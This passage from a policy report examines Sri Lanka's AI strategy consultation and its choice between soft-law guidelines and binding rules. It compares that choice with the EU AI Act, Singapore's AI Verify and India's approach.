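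One of those speakers, Merl Chandana of LIRNEasia, had also served on a CFSAI sub-committee, and Ranawana both presented the strategy and closed the meeting. It is normal for authors to explain their own draft, but this makes a public record of outside objections more important, and none appears to exist. As far as can be found, the ministry has not published the responses, a summary of them or a list of changes. It has not released a revised strategy either, so outsiders cannot tell whether any comment changed the text.

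Access Now was more positive, calling the consultation "one step in a good open participatory process". But it wrote that in January 2025, before it could judge the result. It wanted representatives from the fields where government would use AI, such as health care and agriculture, to take part in the discussion from the formative stages.

Ranawana later promised another paper, on AI legislation, within two or three months. The Daily Mirror's *Sri Lanka to unveil AI legislative roadmap in coming months* is undated, but it mentions a new AI advisory committee that Biometric Update's *Sri Lanka emphasizes AI for digital economy growth* described in June 2025 as recently appointed, so the promise probably dates from around then. No such paper appears to have come out.

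### Soft law or binding rules

Gunawardene compares national rules only once, when he contrasts India's labelling measures with the lack of them elsewhere in South Asia. He does not discuss the European Union's AI Act, Singapore or the general choice between soft law and binding rules, so the wider comparison comes from other people.

The CFSAI planned to move slowly. In the first year the government would write guidelines, appoint an expert council and study existing laws for gaps. A fuller governance framework would follow in the second and third years, and updates to existing laws in the fourth year or later. The EU's AI Act shares the committee's principle of closer oversight for riskier uses, but applies it through binding law. It classes AI in education, essential public services and road traffic as "high risk" and places stricter duties on those responsible for it.

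Singapore's influence is more direct. The committee wanted to adapt AI Verify in the first year. Companies use this free Singaporean toolkit to test their AI systems against governance standards. The committee also proposed a regulatory sandbox like Singapore's, in which companies try out new systems under official supervision. But Singapore has a data protection agency with considerable expertise to support its framework, while Mohanty reports delays in getting Sri Lanka's Data Protection Authority working.

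India considered a dedicated AI law before choosing guidelines backed by existing legislation. Chandana told Munasinghe that India was a relevant model because both countries have limited resources, although India has stronger technical and policy staff in its central government. India also has far more money. Mohanty puts the initial budget of its AI programme at about US$1.2 billion, compared with roughly US$5 million in Sri Lanka's 2024 budget. Although India preferred guidelines, it has since made labelling compulsory to address one particular harm.

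Mohanty found in February 2026 that none of India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan had a separate AI law or immediate plans for one. Bangladesh's draft policy comes closer to the European approach, with strict oversight of systems that affect public safety or fundamental rights. Sri Lanka may be moving in that direction too, since the digital economy bill that Xinhua reported in June would create enforcement powers. The government has not yet published the bill, so the duties it would place on users or makers of AI are unknown.

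Because Sri Lanka has a shortage of regulators, Chandana proposes that existing authorities extend the laws they enforce to cover AI. For example, if a shop's algorithm charged some customers more without explanation, the Consumer Affairs Authority could treat that as an unfair trade practice without a new Act of Parliament. He also argues that expensive audits for low-risk products would hurt small firms, and that detailed rules may be obsolete by the time they take effect. His case deserves weight, but he helped develop the strategy he is defending. He also reviewed a draft of Mohanty's paper, so he and Mohanty are not fully independent sources.

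Applying old laws to AI also takes capacity. An official would have to work out how the shop's algorithm set its prices and then persuade a court that an Act drafted for traditional goods covers it. Chandana accepts that judges, lawyers and regulators would need training. A narrow new rule, such as a ban on indiscriminate face scanning in public places, would leave them less to interpret. Access Now wants enforceable data protection in place before the government develops AI for sensitive services, because a later remedy may not undo the harm.

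Binding rules still need someone to enforce them, and Sri Lanka's experience with election guidelines is discouraging. The country probably lacks the means at present for a law as large as the EU's, but it may be able to manage a few narrow duties. One candidate, which Chandana and Access Now both support, is a public register of the AI systems that government uses. Chandana presents it as a soft-law tool, while Access Now would make it mandatory.
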